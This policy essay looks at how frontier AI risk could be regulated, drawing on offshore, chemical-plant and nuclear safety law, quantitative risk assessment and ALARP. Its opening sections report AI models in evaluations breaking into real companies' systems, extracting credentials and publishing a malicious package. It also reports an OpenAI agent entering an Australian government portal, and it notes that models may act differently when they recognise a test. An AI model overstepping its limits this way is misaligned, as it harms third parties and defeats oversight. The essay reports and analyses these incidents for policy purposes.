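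The most serious case involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so the model attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It concluded that the target was real and carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

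OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days. These were separate from the July intrusion into Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reports that Irregular attributed the three companies' cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether it had affected other clients. By September, Anthropic had raised its count to four incidents.

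There is a straightforward case for blaming the contractor, Irregular, which was involved in all these tests. In The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepts that it made an error, though he says the models compounded it by acting in unexpected ways. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an openly hostile account, blames Irregular for the hacking at all three companies and suggests that it may be beyond American oversight because it is an Israeli firm.

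But Irregular did not control everything that went wrong. Anthropic had trained the models, including the one that carried on after recognising a real target. It ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public release, which is normal in a test of raw ability but makes containment much more important. Its prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Anthropic found the earliest incident, from April, only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and examined the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible, though this is far from accepting legal liability.

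Ability to pay is another reason to put the main duty on the developer. According to The Indian Express, the evaluator Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, which is 8% of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. If the law made evaluators fully liable for what a developer's model does, few would stay in business, and developers would do more of the testing themselves.

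The offshore licensee is a useful precedent. A developer could hire an evaluator but would have to ensure the evaluator was competent, and would remain liable for damage during the test. The evaluator would have its own, smaller duty to keep the test environment sealed and to answer a regulator's questions, including questions about other clients with the same flaw.

Offshore law also has a procedure for the sort of misunderstanding Anthropic describes. Under the UK offshore regulations, two installations are in a "combined operation" if work on one serves the other and could materially affect the risk on either. The EU's directive requires the companies involved to agree on how they will coordinate their safety management and to send the regulator a document explaining this. A developer and an evaluator could do the same before a dangerous test, stating who closes the internet connection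 and who checks that it is closed. Different parties should do these two jobs, since the UK regulations do not treat a verifier as independent when it examines something it has been responsible for.

### An Australian portal and an American developer

The duty was much easier to assign when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, because OpenAI had both developed the model and put it to work. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from official documents. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data there, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

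OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without that email. The developer had control of the hazard and nearly all the knowledge about it, while the people exposed to it had neither.

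Yet it is unclear what duty OpenAI had breached under Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that by November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. A likely obstacle is that hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A review for the government suggested making it an offence for a company to fail to prevent harm by a model it has developed, so that prosecutors would not need to prove intent.

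Australia's planned standards would also reach across borders. According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), they would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. It matters whether they would cover the company's internal work abroad or only the products it sells in Australia, because the agent that entered the portal was not a product and a rule limited to products would have missed it. The EU's AI Act has this weakness, because it covers foreign providers that put models on the EU market but generally excludes testing and development before then. The offshore rule on prevention policies, which also covers a company's installations abroad, would be a better model.

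The AI Act does give regulators a local contact. Before putting a general-purpose model on the market, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, although most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and cooperates with the authorities, but has no control over the model. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must warn the EU's AI Office and resign, which leaves the regulator without a local contact just as a dispute begins.

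Market access gives the EU considerable leverage over developers and Australia less, but neither has much leverage over a developer that does not want customers there. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A home-country rule like the one in the offshore directive would therefore do little unless the United States and China adopted it. Britain could still regulate the deployers and cloud hosts on its territory, but they know less about the hazard than developers do.

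### Open weights and the missing operator

Even full cooperation between governments would not solve the problem of open-weight models. A Seveso authority can prohibit a chlorine works from operating because the works has an operator who can shut it down. But an order to the publisher of an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee singles out Chinese open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

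Open-weight models still have some operators. A company that runs one for paying customers controls its own copy, and a regulator can order it to stop. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which many users will rent from a cloud host. Regulating these companies and hosts is worthwhile, but it becomes less effective as smaller models become more capable, and it does not cover a criminal group with its own machines.

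The publisher's duty therefore has to apply before release, as a supplier's does under section 6 of the 1974 Act. Even this comparison overstates what a publisher can do, because a supplier of industrial machinery usually knows its customers and can warn them about a newly discovered fault. The supplier can also pass on part of its duty, but only to a customer that accepts it in writing. A licence forbidding misuse resembles that written acceptance, but the publisher usually cannot find out who has broken it.

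Liability after release is an obvious supplement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems. This works well for a developer whose weights are stolen. But a publisher that deliberately gives the weights away could be liable for every crime committed with the model. That would in effect ban open release, even of models that add little to what criminals can already do.

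A fairer rule would make the publisher liable for severe harms that competent testing before release, including tests with the safeguards removed, would have shown to be likely. Even then, compensation would depend on the publisher's assets or insurance. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps nuclear liability at the insurance available to the industry, which gets victims paid quickly but does not limit the damage. A university laboratory or small start-up that publishes a dangerous model might have almost nothing to pay with. Publishing a model above a fixed level of dangerous capability therefore needs a regulator's acceptance in advance, even if the law lets developers release hosted models without it.

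## Estimating risk without a physical model of the hazard

A regulator deciding whether to accept a model before release needs a way to judge how likely the model is to contribute to a major accident. Chemical companies often use quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. The method combines physics with records of past equipment failures. Researchers are now adapting it to AI, which has no comparable physics and very few records.

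### From a broken pipe to a number of deaths

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a real site that stores ammonia for a fertiliser plant, and how analysts assessed it. The site has a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and unloading points for ships and lorries.

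The analysts first list the ways ammonia could escape. Some of them start from the accident and work back to its causes, while others go through the plant asking what would happen if each device failed. This step relies mostly on experience and judgement.

To estimate how often each release will happen, they use records. Databases give failure rates for standard equipment, such as one rupture a year for every 10 million metres of pipe. At that rate, a 10-metre pipe in use for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours has a rupture frequency of

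10⁻⁷ × 10 × 8,000/8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year,

or about once in 1.1 million years. Three of the teams in the study got this figure for the plant's main feed pipe.

The analysts then use physics to calculate how fast the ammonia comes out, given the pressure and the size of the hole. Further models estimate how much of it evaporates and how far the wind carries the cloud, and the analysts repeat the calculation for different weather.

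The next step, from dose to death, relies on toxicology. Analysts use a "probit" equation of the form

Pr = a + b ln(Cⁿt)

where C is the concentration, t is the exposure time, and a, b and n are constants for the substance. A value of 5 means that half the people exposed would die. French planners assume that 6,200 parts per million of ammonia for 30 minutes would kill 1%.

Finally, the analysts combine the results into two measures, individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an accident kills someone who stays at a given spot all the time. Suppose the wind would carry ammonia from our broken pipe towards a particular house 10% of the time, and the dose there would kill one person in five. The pipe adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1 in 55 million a year, to the individual risk at that house. The analysts add up the contributions from every release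 and draw contours of equal risk on a map. Societal risk also accounts for how many people live nearby. It is a curve showing how often an accident would kill at least a given number of people.

### Seven assessments of the same plant

The EU-funded ASSURANCE project tested how reliable these calculations are. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams, including one from HSE, assessed the same ammonia store using their own methods. They had the same documents and could question the plant's staff. The coordinators invented the population data, partly to make differences easier to see. Lauridsen and colleagues report the spread in the results.

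| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe, per year | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 |
| The same, after agreeing on its length and use | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 220,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the lorry unloading arm, after similar agreement | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 480 | 14,000 |
| Distance at which a burst pressurised tank would kill 1% | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
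| Average radius of the contour for an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| Deaths in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe came from different assumptions about its length and use, rather than about how often pipes break. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one thought the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Once the coordinators fixed these details, the spread in their estimates fell from a factor of 20,000 to 6.

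The same treatment helped little with the lorry unloading arm. One team had split the arm's failure into four causes, only one of which appeared in any database. The team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this an exception and say the other frequencies generally agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude. Their own figures show somewhat wider disagreement, with a ratio of 615 for the ship unloading arm and more than 3,000 for a burst lorry tank.

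The teams' physical estimates agreed more closely, but only where the teams understood the process and had defined the accident in the same way. Their estimates of how fast ammonia would escape differed by at most a factor of 16. But for a spill from a ship's tank onto water, their estimates ranged from 8% to 60% for the share of ammonia that would evaporate, and from 65 metres to 10 kilometres for the lethal distance. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold.

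These differences affect decisions such as where to allow housing. A planner would have kept homes 570 metres from the pressurised tanks on one team's advice and 3,800 metres away on another's. Asking each team for its margin of error might not have warned the planner, because an earlier European exercise had found that the error ranges individual teams gave were much narrower than the differences between teams.

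All seven teams identified the most important accidents, and the six that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which were most and least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required, without estimating how probable each failure was, and its ranking differed in important places. It ranked a burst lorry tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six ranked it among the least likely. It also ranked a failure of the ship unloading arm among the least likely, though four of the other six ranked it among the most likely.

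### What replaces each step for AI

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what counts as state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change.

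A list of threat scenarios takes the place of a list of releases. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest drawing these scenarios from published research and from open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has specified in advance. Developers would then break each scenario into steps they can measure. For instance, a criminal group trying to extort a company has to get into its network, avoid detection and install malware.

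*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and its companion on cyberattacks, both from the non-profit SaferAI, turn such scenarios into numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses roughly this calculation:

expected damage a year = groups × attempts per group × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ … × damage per success

where each p is the probability that the attackers complete one step. With 50 groups, four attempts each and three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 (all invented figures), there would be two successful attacks a year. If AI doubled the last probability, there would be four.

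The modellers first estimate each quantity for attackers with little or no AI, using past cases and reports on real attackers. They then estimate how much a particular AI model would change it, using the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The score alone is weak evidence of the model's effect on crime, so the modellers ask experts to estimate, for instance, how much more often a group would complete a step with help from a model that solves a given share of the problems. They express each answer as a range, draw a value from every range thousands of times, and run the calculation each time to get a range for the total damage.

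Expert estimates thus replace both the failure database and the dispersion model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study, a structured procedure for collecting and revising expert estimates, in which nine cybersecurity specialists assessed a single scenario. To produce more estimates, the researchers tried using language models instead of experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. This is a weak basis for a number that might determine whether a company may release a product. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is circular.

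Another design uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The modeller can then show, for example, that attackers who write good malware are also likely to be good at hiding it. But the modeller must estimate many probabilities, 32 for an effect with five yes-or-no causes and 1,024 for one with ten. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it poorly represents a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

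In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind every choice. They argue that the usual method of combining component failure rates does not carry over to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing the model through further training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Broad bands seem more justified than precise figures for now, since even teams with decades of records on pipes and tanks often produced estimates that differed by a factor of ten or more.

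### One measured input

Experiments could replace some of the guesses. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a sequence of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. Pooling results from individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

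The result leaves open whether AI helps, because the interval includes no effect, a reduction of a quarter, and an increase of more than two and a half times. So few people finished the sequence that the difference between the groups on the main measure is very weak evidence either way.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a biological attack by a novice is 1 in 10,000 a year without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as it multiplies the chance of success on a task. The estimated factor of 1.4 would raise the chance of an attack to about 1 in 7,100 a year. At the ends of the interval, it would be 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 3,800.

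The highest estimate is three and a half times the lowest, which is a narrow range compared with the one for the ammonia plant. But this range covers only the uncertainty in the trial, and the baseline is invented. If the true baseline could be ten times higher or lower, the range becomes 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 380. The calculation also assumes that volunteers resemble attackers and that AI does not lead more people to attempt an attack, and a larger trial of the same kind would not settle whether either assumption is true.

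Uncertainty grows when several steps are combined. If an attack needed five steps and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the overall factor would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. All five factors come from the same trial, so if one is too high they all are, and the interval for the overall factor is about 0.2 to 120. The upper end is unrealistic if novices already complete some of the steps fairly often. Treating the errors as independent would narrow the interval to roughly 1.3 to 22 and make it seem certain that AI increases the danger. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified.

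### The case for and against putting numbers on AI risk

The ammonia plant exercise is a good argument for using numbers, even though the teams' results varied. Each team had to write down the length of the pipe, so the coordinators could see that the teams had assumed different pipes. If all seven reports had simply called a rupture "unlikely", the disagreement might have gone unnoticed. Two AI companies that both describe a risk as low could disagree just as much, and a regulator would have no way to find out.

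Numbers can also help a regulator choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different totals for expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order. The ASSURANCE teams agreed on which accidents were most likely, which supports this to some extent, but they ranked the accidents using failure data that is not available for AI.

Opponents worry most about false precision. An official who reads "1 in 7,100 a year" may take it as a measurement when it is mostly opinion. In the ammonia study, three guesses about an unloading arm changed a result by a factor of hundreds, and nearly every input in an AI risk model is a guess of that kind.

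More experience will not quickly make up for the lack of a physical model. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which initially found three break-ins at outside organisations, is one of the few sources that resemble a failure record. That is about one break-in per 47,000 runs, but the figure doesn't separate runs that could reach the internet from those that could not, and it may not apply to the next model.

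Another problem is that a model, unlike a pipe, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The rate of harmful behaviour in an evaluation could therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary use, and repeating the same test would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

Perhaps the most serious objection for a regulator is that the totals are incomplete, because modellers can cover only some of the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm. Several workshop participants therefore thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A regulator can use a lower bound to justify refusing a release if the bound is already too high, but not to justify allowing one.

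### Strength of knowledge as part of risk

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has a partial answer to these objections. In 2015, it clarified in its petroleum regulations that risk means the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainty. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator, explain that companies had often used a narrower idea of risk that focused on probabilities and consequences. They argue that the narrower idea works tolerably well for stable, familiar processes with a history of incidents to learn from, but poorly for new technology.

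Under the Norwegian definition, two risks with the same estimated probability can call for different treatment. A figure of 1 in 10,000 based on decades of pipe failure data is much better supported than the same figure from nine experts, and the company has to take the difference into account. Weak knowledge or very severe potential consequences call for more caution. Havtil's rules also require a company to set criteria for developing, testing and using new technology, and to show by testing under representative conditions that the technology can meet the safety requirements.

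Lootz and colleagues write about AI on oil platforms, such as systems that help to control drilling. Their evidence doesn't bear directly on frontier models, but it does show how hard the principle is to enforce. They found developers who did not know they had to qualify new technology before using it, and managers who relied on a human to step in if the AI failed, without assessing whether anyone could. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz adds that nobody had yet reported an AI incident to the regulator and that the industry had no criteria for doing so. Under the Norwegian definition of risk, this empty incident record is a gap in knowledge, though it might look reassuring on the narrow view.

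A weakness of the principle is that it gives no way to determine how much extra caution a given amount of ignorance requires. A lenient regulator could accept a paragraph admitting uncertainty and change nothing, while a strict one could insist on the worst value in every range. In the five-step example, the worst values would give a yearly risk of about 1 in 80, high enough to block almost any model based on an invented baseline and one small trial.

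An AI regime could make the principle more specific by requiring developers to state, next to each important number, whether it comes from an incident record, an experiment, a benchmark or expert opinion, and how much the result would change if the number were wrong. When a release depends on a number that rests only on opinion, the developer could obtain better evidence, add a safeguard that works even if the estimate is badly wrong, or release the model first to a small group of users it can monitor. The regulator would still have to decide how much remaining risk to allow, because an estimate of the risk doesn't determine what level is acceptable.

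## Deciding how much risk reduction is enough

British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Chemical companies can often apply this test without precise figures, because engineers largely agree on what a well-run plant looks like. AI developers have no such agreement to rely on.

### How a company applies ALARP

The test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway gave way. The Coal Board had a defence if preventing the collapse was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escaped liability only by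 showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Parliament used the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under section 40, a company accused of breaching a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a better safeguard was worth its cost.

A company starts with good practice, the measures that HSE recognises as suitable for that kind of hazard. For a chlorine works, these would include gas detectors and remotely operated shut-off valves. The company then lists further measures that could reduce the risk, such as enclosing the storage tanks in a sealed building. It must adopt each one unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the company can afford a measure doesn't affect this comparison.

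### Limits above and below the trade-off

This weighing of cost against risk applies only between two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, those below the lower limit are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE first defined these three regions for nuclear power stations and later developed them for industry in general.

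The figures most companies use come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. A worker's risk of being killed is intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the risk to a member of the public is intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk to either is broadly acceptable. HSE also proposed that the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year.

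These limits partly reflect what British society already put up with. According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it approximated the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers the limit quite lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical sites. Nicholls adds that the published limits are maximums for all hazards together, so a company assessing a single accident scenario must use a stricter target. Otherwise ten scenarios could each meet the limit while their combined risk far exceeded it.

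### A worked example for an AI model

Suppose a developer estimates that its model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and that a better monitoring system would halve that chance. The system would save

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 1,000 = 0.05 expected lives a year.

If a life is valued at £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use, the benefit is worth £100,000 a year. Gross disproportion means the developer must be willing to spend well over this. HSE has no fixed multiplier, but with a demanding factor of 10, the developer would have to install the system if it cost up to about £1 million a year.

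If the true chance of the event is 100 times higher, or 1 in 100 a year, the same calculation justifies spending £100 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's threshold for a "large" developer, £1 million is roughly a day's revenue and £100 million is more than three months' worth. Spending £1 million could cover some extra monitoring, while being justified in spending £100 million could justify delaying the model.

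An error of this size is quite possible. The previous section's illustrative estimates of the probability of a biological attack ranged from 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 380 a year. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, halving its probability would justify spending from about £74,000 to £26 million a year.

A more basic problem with the example is that the risk may be too high for any trade-off. If HSE's limit for 50 deaths is scaled in proportion, an event with 1,000 deaths becomes intolerable above 1 in 100,000 a year. The model is ten times over this limit before the developer installs the monitoring system and five times over it afterwards. Spending £1 million would then not be enough to permit its release.

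Proportional scaling is only one option, and regulators disagree widely about how often large accidents are acceptable, so an AI regulator could not simply copy a single industrial limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Britain's criteria for transporting dangerous substances set the unacceptable level at 1 in 10,000, the same figure the example starts from, while Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in a billion.

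### What AI developers use instead

Developers mostly avoid such calculations by using capability thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only the companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write one of the policies.

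None of the 12 companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came close on severity, defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not say what probability of such harm would make it stop. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them.

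Companies have a legal reason to keep their risk commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The state can enforce a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several developers also assess marginal risk, the amount by which a model increases risk above some baseline. Criminals attacked computer networks before language models existed, so it would make little sense to blame a new model for all cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, provided that developers express it in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

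Choosing a baseline for measuring a model's added risk is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models. In the policies Stelling and colleagues assessed, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy added a provision that lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

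A moving baseline can let total risk grow a lot without any company breaking its rule. Suppose each new model may be up to 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000. After ten releases that each add the full 20%, the chance is about 6.2 times as high (1.2¹⁰), or roughly 1 in 1,600. Every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference. With a baseline fixed at the start, the second release would have broken the rule.

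European transport regulation avoids this with a comparative rule. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so risk cannot rise in small steps from one system to the next. An AI law could adopt the same rule, or it could compare every model's risk with the level at a fixed date before the most dangerous capabilities appeared.

### Anthropic's competitor clause

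How a company compares with its rivals can affect whether it stops as well as what it releases. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, went further and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened parts of their policies.

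The case for the clause is that a careful developer's pause may achieve little if a less careful developer releases a similar model a month later. The pause could even increase the danger by letting the less careful developer set the pace. A developer could argue in ALARP's terms that the pause is very expensive and hardly reduces the risk to the public.

However, the argument is a weak defence against a legal duty. A chlorine works with a failing tank cannot justify staying open by arguing that its customers would otherwise buy from a more dangerous plant, because its duty concerns the risk from its own operations. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the developer would have to prove that a competitor was about to create the same danger, and it rarely knows enough about a competitor's unreleased models to do so. If the risk were above the upper limit, the cost of pausing would be irrelevant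 in any case.

A common duty would also weaken the reason for the clause, since every developer under the same regulator would have to stop at the same point. It would not bind a rival in a country without such a law. A government might then accept more risk for strategic reasons, but it should make that decision itself and publish the higher limit, because a company that wants to release its model would benefit from a higher limit.

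### Starting without settled good practice

ALARP normally begins with good practice, but frontier AI has little good practice to draw on. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) note that other industries derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks.

The gap looks smaller for security than for misuse safeguards. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the strongest commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The equivalent score was 74% for protecting models against theft, because security teams can borrow established methods, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. A regulator could therefore set a standard for security now and require developers to justify anything less. A company would find it hard to call a safeguard impracticable when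 a competitor already uses it. The regulator would still have to check that the competitor does use it and that it works, since a practice can be common across an industry and still be inadequate.

An example with a much narrower AI system shows what developers of frontier models are missing. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, considers a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the model found 62 of 64 cracks. The paper prices every outcome, from £350 for a human inspection to the cost of a ruptured vessel, and compares human inspection, full automation, and a hybrid in which the model refers suspected serious defects to an inspector. If cracks were the only defects, the hybrid would be the best choice when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound.

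The calculation works because the model has one task, and the researchers knew its failure rate and had assumed a cost for each failure. A developer of a general-purpose model can do something similar for a narrow question, such as whether a second misuse filter would prevent enough misuse to justify the requests it would wrongly block, but it cannot add up the results for everything users might do.

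### Vast benefits and unlimited harm

Developers may respond to demands for more safeguards by citing the benefits of releasing a model sooner. If a model would speed up medical research enough to save 12,000 lives a year, a month's delay would result in 1,000 deaths, while the monitoring system in the example would save 0.05 lives a year. Almost any safeguard that delays release would look grossly disproportionate beside such a claim.

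Some regulators do weigh benefits against risks. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation to set an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. They doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with great uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify.

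A regulator could at least require developers to count risks and benefits in the same way. A developer that counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors already offer should also count only the added benefit, which may be a few weeks of slightly better research assistance. The regulator could also ask whether a limited release to hospitals and laboratories would bring most of the medical benefit. ALARP suits this kind of question because it requires the regulator to compare particular safeguards, not to judge whether AI is good or bad overall.

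The possibility of human extinction is harder to account for. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest using ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), which lets the company deploy the system once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

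The arithmetic does not work if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in its probability then has infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. Capping the harm at 8 billion deaths makes the benefit finite, but the result still depends heavily on the probability. With the same value of life and the same factor of 10, halving a yearly chance of 1 in a million would justify spending £80 billion a year, while halving a chance of 1 in a billion would justify £80 million. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, so a developer can't use the calculation to decide how much to spend.

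Feakins and colleagues' defence of ALARP is better as an argument about procedure. They want developers to address risks from the start of development until the system is retired, and to document what they did about each risk and who accepted the remaining risk. A developer that can't estimate the probability of loss of control can still list the available safeguards and explain why it rejected any of them, and a regulator or court can examine those reasons. This procedure is probably the part of ALARP worth keeping for the most extreme harms.

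An upper limit on probability would not solve the problem either. If HSE's limit for accidents killing 50 people were scaled in proportion to deaths, it would allow an event killing everyone at most once in 800 billion years. No test could show that a model met this standard. A regulator would have to forbid certain capabilities until specified safeguards were in place, and decide whether those safeguards were good enough without a reliable probability.

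### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect such capability rules to a stated level of risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm and identifies the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without more safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes everyday decisions by testing for the capability. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to help decide which general requirements power plants need.

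Starting from a limit on risk has advantages over choosing a capability threshold directly. A limit expressed in deaths or financial loss can apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one area than in the other. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company also stays free to find better safeguards.

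The trial of 153 novices described in the previous section shows how far current evidence falls short of what a numerical risk limit would require. Its illustrative baseline is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack. If the law let a model add no more than 1 in 100,000, the model could multiply that baseline by at most 1.1. The trial's central estimate of 1.4 would mean four times the permitted increase, but its interval of 0.74 to 2.62 also includes values below 1, which would mean the model reduced the risk, so a regulator could not determine from this result whether the model was within the limit.

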